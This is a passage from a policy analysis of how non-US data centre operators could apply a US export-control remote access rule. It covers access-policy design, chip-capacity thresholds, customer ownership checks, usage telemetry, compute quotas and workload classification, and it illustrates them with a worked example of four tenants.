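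It is also uncertain how well zero trust suits a business that rents out computers. Rose and colleagues mainly had in mind organisations protecting their own systems from intruders. They note that an organisation cannot impose its internal policies on outside customers, although it may be able to apply some of them to registered ones. A data centre operator, however, can make checks a condition of the contract. Still, many zero-trust checks only confirm that the person logging in is the real account holder and has a secure device. An employee of a covered company's subsidiary could pass both checks.

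### An existing vocabulary for export controls

An operator that gets facts from several databases needs consistent names for them. OASIS, a standards organisation, maintains a language for writing access policies called XACML (eXtensible Access Control Markup Language). In OASIS's *XACML 3.0 Export Compliance-US (EC-US) Profile Version 1.0* (2015), it added twelve attributes for US export controls, all of which a conforming system must support:

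| Subject of the attribute | Attributes |
|---|---|
| The controlled item | Jurisdiction (the EAR or the separate arms regulations), export control classification, munitions list category, authority to export, effective date, expiration date, work effort |
| The person requesting access | Nationality, current nationality, location, organisation, US-person status |

"Authority to export" can contain a licence number, and "work effort" identifies the project or programme to which the item belongs. Two of the profile's three editors worked for the aircraft manufacturers Boeing and Bell Helicopter, and the attributes suit a company that has to decide which employees and foreign partners may open a controlled technical file. Renting out chips requires several other facts:

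| Fact needed for chip rental | Closest OASIS attribute | What the operator would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimate parent | Organisation | The parent's name and where it has its headquarters |
| Company that benefits from the computing | None | Its name, ultimate parent and headquarters |
| Chips held | None | The number of chips and their TPP |
| Linked sites | None | Which data centres count together |
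| End use | Work effort | The type of use, such as training or recommending products |
| Licence number and expiry | Authority to export, expiration date | The customer, use and amount of TPP that the licence covers |

The remote access rule depends on where companies have their headquarters, so the attributes for people are a poor guide to whether it applies. An operator that checked nationality instead would wrongly treat a Japanese carmaker as a covered company because an employee is a Chinese citizen, and would miss that a German engineer at the Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai group works for one. These errors are also a reason to be careful with the nationality rules in Kim's proposal.

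Even country codes can cause errors. OASIS requires the two-letter codes from the international standard ISO 3166, which gives Hong Kong and Macau their own codes (HK and MO). A policy that checked only for China's code (CN) would therefore miss parent companies in Hong Kong and Macau, which the rule also covers.

The number of chips held needs care because it can change with every order. Suppose an operator counts all its covered customers together, they hold 500 H100s, and two of them each order 200 more at the same moment. Either order alone would bring the total to 700 chips, or about 11.1 million TPP, which is within the limit. Both would bring it to 900 chips, or about 14.2 million TPP, which is over the limit. If the software checks both orders against the same old count, it will permit both. The operator has to reserve chips before answering each order, or process these orders one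 at a time. Hu and colleagues mention storing attributes in advance to avoid delays, but a stored chip count could easily be out of date.

### What happens when a fact is missing

OASIS gives two example policies, and neither handles incomplete records well. One denies access to voice-analysis equipment if the person's current nationality or location is Sudan, Syria, Iran or Pakistan. If the record lists neither, the software finds no match, so the denial does not apply.

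The other example permits employees of a Brazilian and a Canadian company to view certain military technical files, provided that they have no nationality other than Brazilian or Canadian. If an employee's record lists no nationality, the policy would still grant access, because an empty list contains no forbidden nationality. OASIS notes that the request must include all of the employee's nationalities, but the policy does not check this.

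These are teaching examples, and OASIS warns that using the profile does not amount to legal compliance and that neither the responsible US agencies nor any legal expert had reviewed it. Still, an engineer in a hurry might well copy the examples. In a data centre, a blank field for the ultimate parent could cause the same error with more serious results, because companies that want to hide their parent are among the most likely to leave it blank.

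### A policy for the remote access rule

The policy below is for an operator outside the United States and applies to each order for advanced chips. Before applying the rules, the software adds up the TPP that covered companies hold at all linked sites and the TPP that other customers use on their behalf. It then checks the rules in order and stops at the first one that applies, a method called "first-applicable" in XACML.

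1. If the record does not contain current information about the customer's headquarters, its ultimate parent, the company it is computing for and the planned use, hold the order and send it to a compliance officer.
2. If neither the customer nor any company it is computing for is a covered company, permit the order.
3. If a current BIS licence covers the customer, the use and the new amount of TPP, permit the order.
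4. If a compliance officer has approved the use as an exempt recommender system, and the approval is current, permit the order.
5. If the order would leave the TPP count at or below 12,000,000, permit it.
6. Refuse any other order.

The software has to check for missing information first, before it checks for covered companies. Otherwise it could treat a customer with an empty record as one with no Chinese parent and permit the order.

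The policy puts an incomplete order on hold, which keeps the chips unassigned while someone finds the missing information. Refusing the order would turn away many legitimate customers who had forgotten a field, and permitting it would reward customers for leaving fields blank. The general refusal at the other end of the policy rejects orders that the policy's author did not foresee.

A real policy would be longer. For example, it would need the older test of whether a covered company uses more than half of a data centre. The operator would also have to decide whether to count chips under a licence or the recommender exemption towards the total when another covered company places an order.

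Suppliers will also want to know how much computing covered companies can reach in total. An ABAC system is good at answering one request at a time but may be bad at listing in advance everyone who could get access. Hu and colleagues explain that an organisation might have to simulate a request from every known user to produce such a list. An operator that keeps a running total of chips for its policy can give suppliers the figure without simulating requests.

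### Four tenants and 2,000 chips

Consider an operator in Japan with 2,000 H100s, of which 1,200 are in Osaka and 800 in Tokyo. The two sites share workloads, so the operator treats them as linked. It has four tenants, none of which has a licence or an exempt use:

| Tenant | Site | H100s | TPP | Connection with a covered company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a German manufacturer | Osaka | 600 | 9,499,200 | None |
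| B, a Singapore subsidiary | Osaka | 500 | 7,916,000 | Has a Chinese parent |
| C, a US start-up | Tokyo | 300 | 4,749,600 | Trains models for a different Chinese company |
| D, a reseller | Tokyo | 200 | 3,166,400 | Unknown |

Tenant A is straightforward. It has no connection with a covered company, so it could rent all the remaining chips without affecting the count.

Tenant B is a covered company because of its parent. Tenant C is not, but it uses its chips for a covered company, so those chips count too. B and C are each well below the threshold, but together they hold 12,665,600 TPP, which is above it.

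If the threshold applies to each covered company separately, the operator can serve both tenants without a licence. If it applies to all covered companies together, the operator needs a licence or has to take back at least 43 chips, since the limit allows at most 757 H100s.

Counting them together also makes the outcome depend on who orders first. If B came first, the policy would refuse C's order for 300 chips, although it would have permitted an order for 257. If C came first, the policy would refuse B's order instead. The start-up may never have heard of B, and the operator could not fully explain the refusal without revealing something about another customer.

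The answer would change again if the sites were not linked. Only B's chips would count in Osaka and only C's in Tokyo, or C's and D's if D also served covered companies. Neither site would exceed the threshold, even if the operator counted all covered companies together. The answer can therefore depend as much on how the operator connects its buildings as on who its customers are.

Tenant D's chips may count too, because the Bureau of Industry and Security includes "direct or indirect access" in the control. The policy would hold any new order from D until the operator learned who D's end users were. Meanwhile, the operator can compare the best and worst cases to see whether the end users' identity makes a difference.

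D's missing information does not affect whether the operator needs a licence today, on either reading of the threshold. If the threshold applies to each company separately, the worst case is that D resells all 200 chips to B's parent. That group would then have 700 chips, or 11,082,400 TPP, which is still within the limit. If the threshold applies to the total, B and C exceed it even if none of D's chips serve a covered company.

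Who D's customers are could matter as soon as B wanted more chips. With a separate limit for each company, B could have 257 more if D's customers had nothing to do with B's parent, but only 57 if D was reselling all its chips to that parent's group. The operator would need to ask D about its customers before answering B.

### Why code forces a choice

The rule's text can leave open whether the threshold applies to each covered company separately or to all of them combined. A programmer has to choose one reading, because the software must add up the chips of either one corporate group or all the groups.

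This is a familiar problem in access control. Hu and colleagues observe that policies in ordinary language may be ambiguous, which makes them hard to turn into rules that a machine can enforce. An engineer may well resolve the ambiguity without realising it exists. If the engineer followed a National Law Review article that applies the threshold to "a company", for example, the software would count each company separately. The operator might then have 100,000 consistent log entries for permitted orders, all based on an interpretation that BIS might reject.

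An operator can reduce this risk by making the interpretation a visible setting that a named lawyer must approve, and by recording the setting with each decision. It can also run both versions and alert a compliance officer when their results differ, as they do for Tenant C. It would be useful to test a new policy on all four tenants before putting it into service, because a test with only one Chinese customer would not show which version the engineer had written.

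But operators may choose differently. If one operator counted all covered companies together and refused C, C could move to a competitor that counted them separately. The more cautious operator would lose business, and the Chinese company would get its model anyway. BIS could prevent this by including a worked example in the final rule, with two unrelated covered companies and a number of chips for each. That would probably help programmers more than a longer definition.

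### What software can check and what needs judgement

Software is well suited to checking conditions that involve counts, dates and locations. It can add up TPP, compare a licence's expiry date with today's date, check whether a country is on a list and find out which building contains a chip. Once the operator has the facts, these checks require no judgement, so two competent programmers with the same data should get the same answers. The data may still be wrong, and establishing who really owns a customer is a separate task.

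"Knowledge" is harder, because under the EAR it includes awareness of a high probability and can depend on what a company's staff have learned. The decision point can use only the facts that someone has entered. Suppose the operator's account manager for C learns that C's main client is in Shenzhen but leaves the client field blank. The operator may then have knowledge in the legal sense even though the fact is in none of its databases.

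Software can help by combining warning signs and alerting a compliance officer, for example when a customer with no recorded Chinese connection pays from a Hong Kong bank account and logs in mostly during Beijing office hours. Letting the software decide whether those signs amount to a high probability of a Chinese connection would be risky, because a Taiwanese or Singaporean company might produce the same pattern. An operator that investigated the alert could also use it as evidence that it had been careful, but would find it harder to claim ignorance if it had ignored the alert.

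The words "for an entity", and the similar "to or for" in the new rule, also leave it unclear whether all of C's chips count or only those it uses for the Chinese company. C might use only 120 of its 300 chips for that company and the rest for its own products. If only those 120 count, the total for B and C falls to 9,815,840 TPP, and the operator does not need a licence on either reading.

Suppose C instead uses all 300 chips for the Chinese company on two working days out of five. The client gets the same share of the computing, but TPP does not depend on how long the chips are used, so there is a good argument for counting all 300. Whoever chooses between these figures has to understand how C organises its work and what it has promised its client. C's contract would be a better source for this than the operator's usage records.

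The exemption for recommender systems requires exclusive use, which is easier to disprove with software than to prove. A single job of another kind disproves it, but to prove it the operator would have to identify every job the customer ran, and the customer may not let the operator see them. The operator will usually have to rely partly on the customer's promises and the design of the system.

A practical solution is for a person to make these judgements and the software to apply them. A compliance officer could read C's contract, decide that all 300 chips count, and enter the decision with the reasons and a review date. The policy would then use this decision like any other attribute and hold C's orders if the review was overdue. Hu and colleagues use the term "metaattributes" for information about an attribute, such as who supplied it and how recent or reliable it is, and note that a system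 can use this information in access decisions.

Without that information, a guess in a database looks the same as a careful finding. An entry that C does no work for covered companies could come from someone who spent a day reviewing C's contracts, or from a salesperson who ticked a box to close a deal. The policy could accept such entries only from compliance staff, whose pay should not depend on whether the customer gets its chips.

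## How does an operator establish who its customer is?

An operator needs facts about each customer to apply its access policy, and the customer supplies most of them. A company may make an honest mistake on a form, or fill it in carefully to hide a Chinese parent. The operator therefore has to check this information against other evidence, and check it again when ownership changes.

### Legal identity and headquarters

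The operator first has to establish that the customer exists. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) suggested asking large users of computing power for proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number and the names of directors and senior managers. The provider would then check these against government registers. Most companies should already have the documents, because their banks ask for them too.

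Such documents are good evidence that a company exists but poor evidence of who owns or controls it. A shell company, which has no real business, can have genuine papers. One organisation can also open accounts through several companies, so that each looks like a small customer. Shared directors or payment details may reveal the connection. A shared address is weaker evidence, because a company-formation agent may register hundreds of unrelated clients at its own office.

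A company's headquarters may not be at its registered address. A business can register in Singapore while its executives work in Shenzhen. The operator can check where senior managers work and what address the company gives in its annual report, but these may be in different countries. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) reports that BIS, in guidance of 31 May 2026, reminded chip sellers to check a recipient's headquarters and ultimate parent as well as its location.

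### Ultimate parent, ownership and control

To find the customer's ultimate parent, the operator traces the chain of owners up to a company that has no parent. It can use the customer's group chart, audited accounts and the company registers of each country in the chain. If one of those countries keeps ownership secret, the operator may have only the customer's word for the owners above that point.

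Control is harder to establish than ownership. Egan and Heim use the US Treasury's definition of a beneficial owner as a person who exercises substantial control over a company or who owns or controls at least 25% of it. Suppose an investor in Beijing owns 40% of a holding company, which owns 60% of the customer. The investor's indirect stake is 24% (40% of 60%), just below the 25% threshold. But if the investor can appoint most of the holding company's board, it may control the whole 60% stake and therefore the customer, which an operator that looked only at percentages would miss.

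BIS dealt with similar problems in its Affiliates Rule of September 2025. The rule extended the restrictions of the Entity List and two other lists to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed parties. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *BIS's 50% Affiliates Rule* (2025), the Trump administration soon announced that it would suspend the rule from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China. The rule is still a useful guide to what BIS considers a proper ownership check.

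Under the Affiliates Rule, exporters had to add up the stakes of all listed owners, so a company with one listed owner at 30% and another at 25% was over the limit. An exporter that knew of a listed owner but not the size of its stake had to find out, according to Mondaq's *New US Commerce Department Global License Requirements* (2025). If it failed, it could apply for a licence and explain what it had tried. A significant minority stake or a shared board member was a red flag that the exporter had to resolve before going ahead, according to Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Publishes Interim Final Rule Implementing 'Affiliate' Rule* (2025).

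Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025) concluded that companies could not comply with the rule without ownership information up to the ultimate owner. Screening names against BIS's lists would not have been enough, because the lists named just over 3,000 entities and their affiliates probably brought the total into the tens of thousands. The remote access rule covers far more companies than that.

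### End use and the customer's own customers

Operators can ask customers what they plan to do with the chips, but Egan and Heim acknowledge that the answers are hard to verify. Cloud providers promise their customers privacy, and some sell "confidential computing", which is designed to stop even the provider from seeing a customer's data. An operator can still compare the answers with the order. If a customer says it will run a small chatbot but orders 1,000 chips on a fast internal network, the operator should ask why. However, the order will not show who will receive the finished model.

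Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* recommends that operators obtain written certifications of use from customers and compare them with the customers' requests and press statements. If a start-up certifies that it does no work for Chinese companies and then announces a partnership with one, the operator has reason to investigate.

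The customer's own customers are the hardest to check because the operator has no contract with them. A reseller may not know who they are, or may not want to name them for fear that the operator will poach them. A company that trains models for others may not resell any computing, so only its client contracts would show who the work is for. The operator needs the right to see those contracts or to send an auditor who can.

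### When to check again

Egan and Heim recommend continuous monitoring and Greenberg Traurig recommends periodic recertification, but neither sets an interval. An operator might adopt a schedule like this one:

| Fact | Routine check | Reason to check sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | Every year | New name, directors or payment details |
| Headquarters | Every year | Senior managers move to another country |
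| Ultimate parent | Every three months for large tenants | Merger, sale or new holding company |
| Ownership and control | Every three months for large tenants | New investor or board member |
| End use | Whenever the contract is renewed or extended | A different kind of order, or a public statement that conflicts with the certification |
| Customer's customers | Every month for resellers | A new end user or a large increase in use |

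Ownership can change at any time, so the last column matters more than the middle one. An operator would also need a contract term requiring customers to report these events, preferably in advance.

### Red flags and legal advice

BIS wrote its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 2025) for companies that sell chips to data centres and cloud providers. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) reports that the guidance contains eleven new red flags and seven recommended checks. One red flag is a customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent the seller cannot determine. Another is a data centre that cannot confirm it has enough power, cooling and space for the chips, which may mean they are going somewhere else.

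A third red flag is a cloud provider that "does not or cannot affirm" that its users are not headquartered in China. A&O Shearman's *AI diffusion rule rescinded* noted that BIS now referred specifically to non-US cloud providers, whereas its earlier rules and guidance had mentioned only US ones.

This third red flag does not match the November 2026 rule well. An operator with a single Chinese tenant on eight H100s could not give the assurance, even though the rule would let it serve that tenant without a licence. An operator could also give the assurance while serving large customers from Russia or Iran. A supplier would learn more if the operator stated how much TPP is available to covered companies and how it identified those companies.

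Legal advice from 2026 relies less on signed statements. Morgan Lewis warns data centres not to take "false comfort" in standard contract clauses and self-certifications, which are still necessary but may not outweigh other signs of a violation. It cites a July 2025 settlement, the first of its kind for BIS, in which an exporter accepted a $140 million penalty for violations it had "reason to know" about. Morgan Lewis recommends a "high probability" protocol, a standard set of criteria that staff apply to every doubtful case. It accepts that many of their judgements will be wrong, but the protocol would make them consistent and leave a record of the reasons.

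Some customers in China may be unable to sign a contract that acknowledges US export controls. Morgan Lewis suggests a neutral clause in which each side promises to give the other the accurate information it needs to comply with its own laws. Such a clause would cover information about ownership and end use, but it doesn't settle what happens if that information shows that a licence is needed.

Greenberg Traurig extends the advice to operators that only house their tenants' servers. Export controls still apply to a chip after delivery, although these operators may have assumed that compliance was the tenant's problem. The firm advises them to ask for the chips' export classification and licence details, and to reserve the right to audit the tenant and end the lease. An operator that ignores a red flag usually cannot excuse itself by saying that an intermediary failed to collect the information.

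### The 2023 proposal for compute providers

US cloud providers had no duty to verify who their customers were when Egan and Heim proposed that the government require KYC checks for customers using very large amounts of computing. The threshold would be based on the total number of operations a customer performed, starting at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. The government would review the threshold regularly as training methods improved.

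Providers charge by the chip-hour, so they could calculate a customer's total computing use from its bills. Since this total grows over time, Egan and Heim suggested warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. The provider would complete its checks before the customer reached the threshold, and would cut off any customer that reached it unchecked. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because developers of the largest models use far more computing than almost everyone else.

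The provider would have to identify the customer's beneficial owners, keep records of whom it served or refused, and report "high-risk" customers to the government. Signs of high risk would include being on the Entity List, unexplained funding, and strong links to a country of concern. Some of these signs would also apply to harmless companies. For instance, a senior manager's current affiliation with a Chinese research institute would count as a link even if the work there had nothing to do with AI.

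A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme, with help from BIS and the Treasury. It could fine providers, order them to stop serving a customer and carry out its own spot checks. Egan and Heim also suggested rewarding employees who reported violations. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers because they thought it would reduce US companies' market share and encourage China to build its own capacity. Only companies on the Entity List would need a licence to go above the threshold.

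In 2026 BIS chose a different design, with a much lower threshold that measures capacity and applies to companies from particular countries. At most 757 H100s fit under the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. Even at their theoretical top speed on 8-bit numbers, they would take more than two years to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have begun to control some models. Egan and Heim wanted providers to report directly to a government unit, but under the remote access rule operators mostly report to their chip suppliers, who may not know how to judge the information.

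A 2021 US executive order also told the Commerce Department to make US cloud providers verify and record the identity of anyone opening an account. The order was meant to stop hackers from renting servers. Egan and Heim note that the government promised to carry it out in its 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy. They suggest a light identity check for every account and a thorough one for customers near the threshold.

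### What banks have learned

Banks have been checking who their customers are for decades. US law requires them to identify customers and their beneficial owners, examine risky customers more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, enforces these duties.

Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and that few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. This is good reason to think that operators will take customer checks more seriously once BIS has penalised one of them. But the number of reports shows only that banks were filing them, and is weak evidence of how much crime they found.

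Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers began splitting large sums across days or accounts, a practice called structuring, which Congress made a crime. A company could similarly divide its computing among accounts or providers, and a single operator would see only part of the total. Egan and Heim propose that providers share information, possibly through private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest. US competition law may limit such sharing. The remote access rule also gives operators little reason to share, because it adds up capacity only within one data centre or a group of linked ones.

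Shell companies remained a problem for banks too, more than fifty years after the Bank Secrecy Act came into force. FinCEN responded with a rule, planned to start in January 2024, that would require companies registered in the United States to report who controls them. The authorities evidently did not think that questions from banks were enough. But a US register would be of limited help to an operator in Japan whose customer is a Singapore company with a parent in the British Virgin Islands.

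Financial institutions in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. That figure and the history of enforcement don't show what share of shell companies the banks detected, so banking offers better evidence about the incentives and costs of checking customers than about how accurate the checks are.

One clear advantage of renting out chips is that there are far fewer large customers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an operator has 10,000 customers, ten of which are hiding a Chinese parent, and that its checks catch nine of the ten but wrongly flag 2% of the others. Staff would have to sort through about 200 false alarms to find the nine real cases. If all ten were among the 200 largest customers and the operator checked only those, it would find the same nine with about four false alarms. Staff could then investigate each flagged customer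 properly. The advantage disappears if the ten spread their orders over many small accounts.

Large customers are also easier to get to know. Egan and Heim point out that an order worth tens of millions of dollars usually involves negotiations with a sales team, and that the provider may already investigate whether the customer can pay. However, banks have international help that operators lack when they come across a suspicious name. The Financial Action Task Force sets common standards and publishes lists of countries with weak safeguards, and 166 national intelligence units exchange information through the Egmont Group.

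### New subsidiaries and takeovers

Tenant B from the previous section, the Singapore subsidiary with 500 H100s, is a simple case as long as it discloses its Chinese parent. A newly formed company would be harder, because it might have no accounts, products or trading history, and its entry in the company register might name only a local director. The operator would have to ask who provided its capital, who appoints its directors and how it will pay for the chips.

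Egan and Heim suggest that a customer that cannot explain its funding could lose access. That seems reasonable for a company that wants hundreds of chips, since a genuine start-up can normally name its investors. But some investors are funds that have promised their own backers confidentiality, so an honest company may be able to explain only part of its funding.

Takeovers are harder still. Suppose B's parent bought Tenant A, the German manufacturer with 600 H100s. The group would then hold 1,100 H100s, or about 17.4 million TPP, and exceed the threshold on either reading of the rule. Without a licence, the operator would have to take back at least 343 chips by the day the sale closed.

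Tenant A would have little reason to report a change of ownership promptly. The press would probably report the sale of a large manufacturer, but the sale of a small private company might not appear in a register for months. The contract should therefore require advance notice, with suspension or termination as the penalty for failing to give it. National Law Review (2026) similarly recommends that suppliers look for changes in use after delivery, not only when they make the sale.

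The operator should also check a sale in the other direction. If B's parent sold B to a Japanese group, B would want the operator to know at once, because its chips might no longer count towards the threshold. The operator should find out whether the former parent still funds B, chooses its directors or receives the results of its computing. If B continues to train models for its former parent, its chips still count towards the threshold.

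### Resellers

Tenant D rents 200 H100s and resells them to customers the operator does not know. National Law Review describes customer checks as already two layers deep. A reseller adds a third layer, and another reseller below it would add a fourth. Each company relies on the records of the one beneath it, so a mistake at the bottom can pass all the way up unnoticed.

The operator could require D to name every end user, but D might reasonably object that the operator could then offer those customers a lower price. An independent auditor could solve this by inspecting D's customer files and telling the operator only how many chips covered companies hold and whether any two tenants belong to the same group. The operator needs to know about shared groups because D might be reselling to B's parent.

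A yearly certificate from D would be of little use if D's customers rent by the hour. D would have to check new customers before giving them access and send the operator regular totals. If D decided that this was too much work for 200 chips, the operator could treat all 200 as if a covered company held them. That is safe but leaves less room for the operator's other Chinese customers. A large operator could accept this more easily than a small one already close to the threshold.

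### The burden on small customers

Critics of KYC can fairly object that honest customers do most of the paperwork. A university group that wants eight chips for a week may give up if it has to supply its directors' home addresses and dates of birth, which Egan and Heim would ask large customers to provide. The owners of a small company may also not want a cloud provider to store such information. Egan and Heim answer that a high threshold would exempt nearly all customers. Their answer is convincing for the scheme they propose, because only a handful of developers were training models on the scale of GPT-4 in 2023, and those could afford a compliance department.

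The answer works less well for the remote access rule if the threshold applies to all covered companies combined, because a hundred Chinese companies with eight H100s each would exceed it. The operator would have to ask even its small customers whether they are covered in order to know which ones to count.

A light check would be enough for most customers. The operator could ask small customers for their company name, headquarters and ultimate parent, compare the answers with a register, and reserve ownership documents and contract reviews for large customers. It could also limit customers who have passed only the light check to a shared pool of, say, 100 H100s, and count the whole pool as if covered companies held it. Known covered companies could then have up to 657 H100s in total without exceeding the threshold, even if every customer in the pool had lied.

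Suppliers might still want more than a customer's own declaration, since BIS expects them to find out whether "any" of a data centre's customers have owners in the restricted countries. BIS could settle the matter by setting an order size below which a declaration is enough. It would have to choose the threshold carefully, because people who wanted to avoid scrutiny would place orders just below it.

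## What can an operator measure about how its chips are used?

Customer checks help an operator find out who is renting its chips. To apply the remote access rule, the operator also has to know how many chips covered companies hold and, if one claims the recommender exemption, what that company uses its chips for. Operators already collect usage data for billing and maintenance. This data is very good for counting chips and reasonable for estimating how much computing a customer has done, but it is much weaker evidence of what the customer was computing.

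### What operators already record

For *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues examined the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them about the data they hold. For billing, providers record which chips a customer has and for how many hours. Customers can hardly falsify these records, because the provider's software assigns the chips. For maintenance, providers track power consumption and network traffic between servers, and some record how busy each chip is and how fast it reads its memory. They also meter data entering and leaving the cluster, and sometimes charge for it, as they do for storage.

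An operator can collect all of this without opening a customer's files. Providers do not normally keep or inspect the customer's code, training data or settings, so they have no direct record of which model a customer ran or what it was for.

Operators need to adjust billing records before using them for export control, because bills record total chip-hours while the legal threshold applies to capacity. Suppose a covered company holds 600 H100s for the first 50 minutes of an hour and 1,200 for the last ten. Its bill would show 700 chip-hours, which is an average of 700 chips, or about 11.1 million TPP. But for ten minutes the company had access to about 19 million TPP, above the threshold of 12 million. The operator should therefore record the highest number of chips each customer holds, as well as the average.

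### When customers bring their own software

How much an operator can see depends on what it rents out. An operator that rents out virtual machines controls the underlying server and may be able to read the chip's usage counters from there. If the virtual machine has direct control of the chip, as it does on some clouds, the operator may need a small reporting program inside the virtual machine. A customer who rents whole servers usually installs its own operating system, so it can decide whether any reporting program runs. Confidential computing further limits what the operator can see by keeping data encrypted even while the chip is working on it.

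The typical differences are:

| Measurement | Virtual machine | Whole servers with the customer's software | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips held and hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Power | Yes | Yes, at the server or rack | Yes, at the server or rack |
| Network traffic | Volume, timing and addresses | The same, if it crosses the operator's network | The same, if it crosses the operator's network |
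| Storage | Amount used | Only on the operator's storage system | Amount only |
| How busy each chip is | Usually | Only if the customer's software reports it | Little or nothing without the customer's help |
| Programs and data | Sometimes possible, but contracts usually restrict it | Not without the customer's login | No |

The operator can count chips in all three cases, so even a very private customer can't hide how much TPP it holds. The operator mostly loses information about how the customer uses the chips. The contract could require a reporting program, although a customer with full control of a server might send false readings.

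*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) explores another option for cases where neither the server nor the chip can be trusted. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the most common type of AI chip.) The operator would run small test computations and time them. The results change when other work is competing for the chip and its memory, so they give statistical signs that the chip is busy. The tests would still need to run on the customer's machines, so the operator would have to reserve the right to run them.

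Confidential computing might eventually help operators as well as obstruct them. Heim and colleagues suggest that customers could use it to prove one fact about a job, such as which model it ran, without revealing anything else. The tools for this need more development, and customers would have to agree to use them.

### Capacity and total computing

TPP ignores rental time, so an operator that wants to know how much computing a customer has done must estimate it separately. Heim and colleagues call this "compute accounting". The simplest method uses billing data:

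Operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves. The operator can assume a typical figure or get a better estimate from the chips' readings.

An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. If it achieves 40% of that, two covered companies might compare like this:

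| | 700 H100s for a year | 1,000 H100s for a day |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 11,082,400 TPP | 15,832,000 TPP |
| Position relative to the legal threshold | Below | Above |
| Duration | 31,536,000 seconds | 86,400 seconds |
| Operations performed | About 8.7 × 10^24 | About 3.4 × 10^22 |

The company with 700 chips does about 256 times as much computing as the other company, but only the other company takes the operator over the threshold. The 700-chip company's total is close to 10^25 operations, a level it would reach in just under 14 months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives this as the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities".

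Regulating capacity still has advantages. An operator can check capacity before assigning any chips, whereas total use becomes excessive only after months of service. A capacity limit also slows a company down, and a model that takes 14 months to train may be out of date when it is finished. But this is a more modest aim than denying the company the computing.

The estimate of total use depends on the assumed utilisation and number format. An operator that cannot read utilisation might assume 100% to be safe, which would raise the estimate for 700 chips from 8.7 × 10^24 operations to about 2.2 × 10^25. If the customer used 8-bit numbers, the chips' peak speed would double, and so would the maximum number of operations. The bill would be the same in every case because customers pay for hours, not operations.

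A meter inside the chip could remove much of this uncertainty. Ansari reports that H100s already contain counters for operations and memory use, but engineers designed them for debugging and not to resist tampering. Ansari also cites an estimate that purpose-built meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to enter service.

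### Compute quotas

In a paper for the Korea Economic Institute of America, ChangHee Kim proposes a compute quota, which would limit total use directly. Kim compares an organisation that trains models continuously on 100 GPUs for six months with one that uses the same hardware for two days of testing. If the GPUs were H100s, both organisations would hold about 1.6 million TPP, roughly an eighth of the legal threshold. But at 40% of peak speed, the first would perform about 6.2 × 10^23 operations and the second about 6.8 × 10^21.

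Kim does not give the quota a formula, a number or a fixed period. The natural formula would apply the same calculation to each of a corporate group's rentals and add up the results:

Quota used = sum, over all rentals in the period, of (chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds)

The choice of period matters because a training run that spans two periods can use both allowances. If a government allowed each covered group 5 × 10^24 operations per calendar year, a company with 700 H100s would use that up in about 209 days. If it started in early June, it would reach its limit at the end of December, receive a new allowance on 1 January and continue until late July. It could then finish a single training run of 10^25 operations without exceeding the quota in either year.

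A rolling period would prevent this. Each day, the operator would add up the company's use over the previous 365 days, so the company would have to stop at the end of December and wait until June for its earliest use to drop out of the total. It could still save its half-trained model and resume later. A lifetime quota would prevent that too, but it would eventually cut off every customer, including those that had only run small jobs.

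The main objection to quotas is that computing is a poor proxy for capability. Better algorithms let a developer train an equally good model with fewer operations, and a company can use far less computing by copying capabilities from someone else's model, as the White House accused Moonshot of doing. Kim accepts that capability also depends on the model's design, the quality of the data, the engineers' skill and how the model is deployed. Kim therefore recommends quotas mainly where long access to powerful chips is closely tied to training advanced models, and not as a measure of all AI risks.

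This qualification makes the proposal more credible but harder to apply. A simple quota counts all operations alike, so a company could use up its allowance by answering millions of shoppers' questions with a small model. If regulators wanted to limit only the training of advanced models, operators would have to distinguish training from other work.

### How workload classification works

Workload classification means inferring from usage data what kind of job a chip is running. The usual goal is to tell whether the chip is training a model or using a finished one to answer requests (called serving or inference).

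A large training run has several recognisable features. According to Heim and colleagues, in 2024 it would probably use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of communication between them and little traffic to the internet. They suggest that providers:

1. List the types of cluster they offer that are powerful enough for advanced training.
2. Record usage data from known jobs on each type.
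3. Use those examples to set simple thresholds or train a classifier, a program that learns to sort jobs into categories.
4. Ask large customers to declare what they are running, compare each declaration with the classifier's answer, and investigate if the two disagree or the classifier is unsure.

Heim and colleagues considered classifying workloads "likely feasible" for large training and serving jobs. They cited classifiers that had reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model designs, but cautioned that researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few types of hardware, so real customers' work would be more varied. Even a 5% error rate could be too high if a provider had to report suspicious customers to a regulator. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists workload classification as an unsolved problem.

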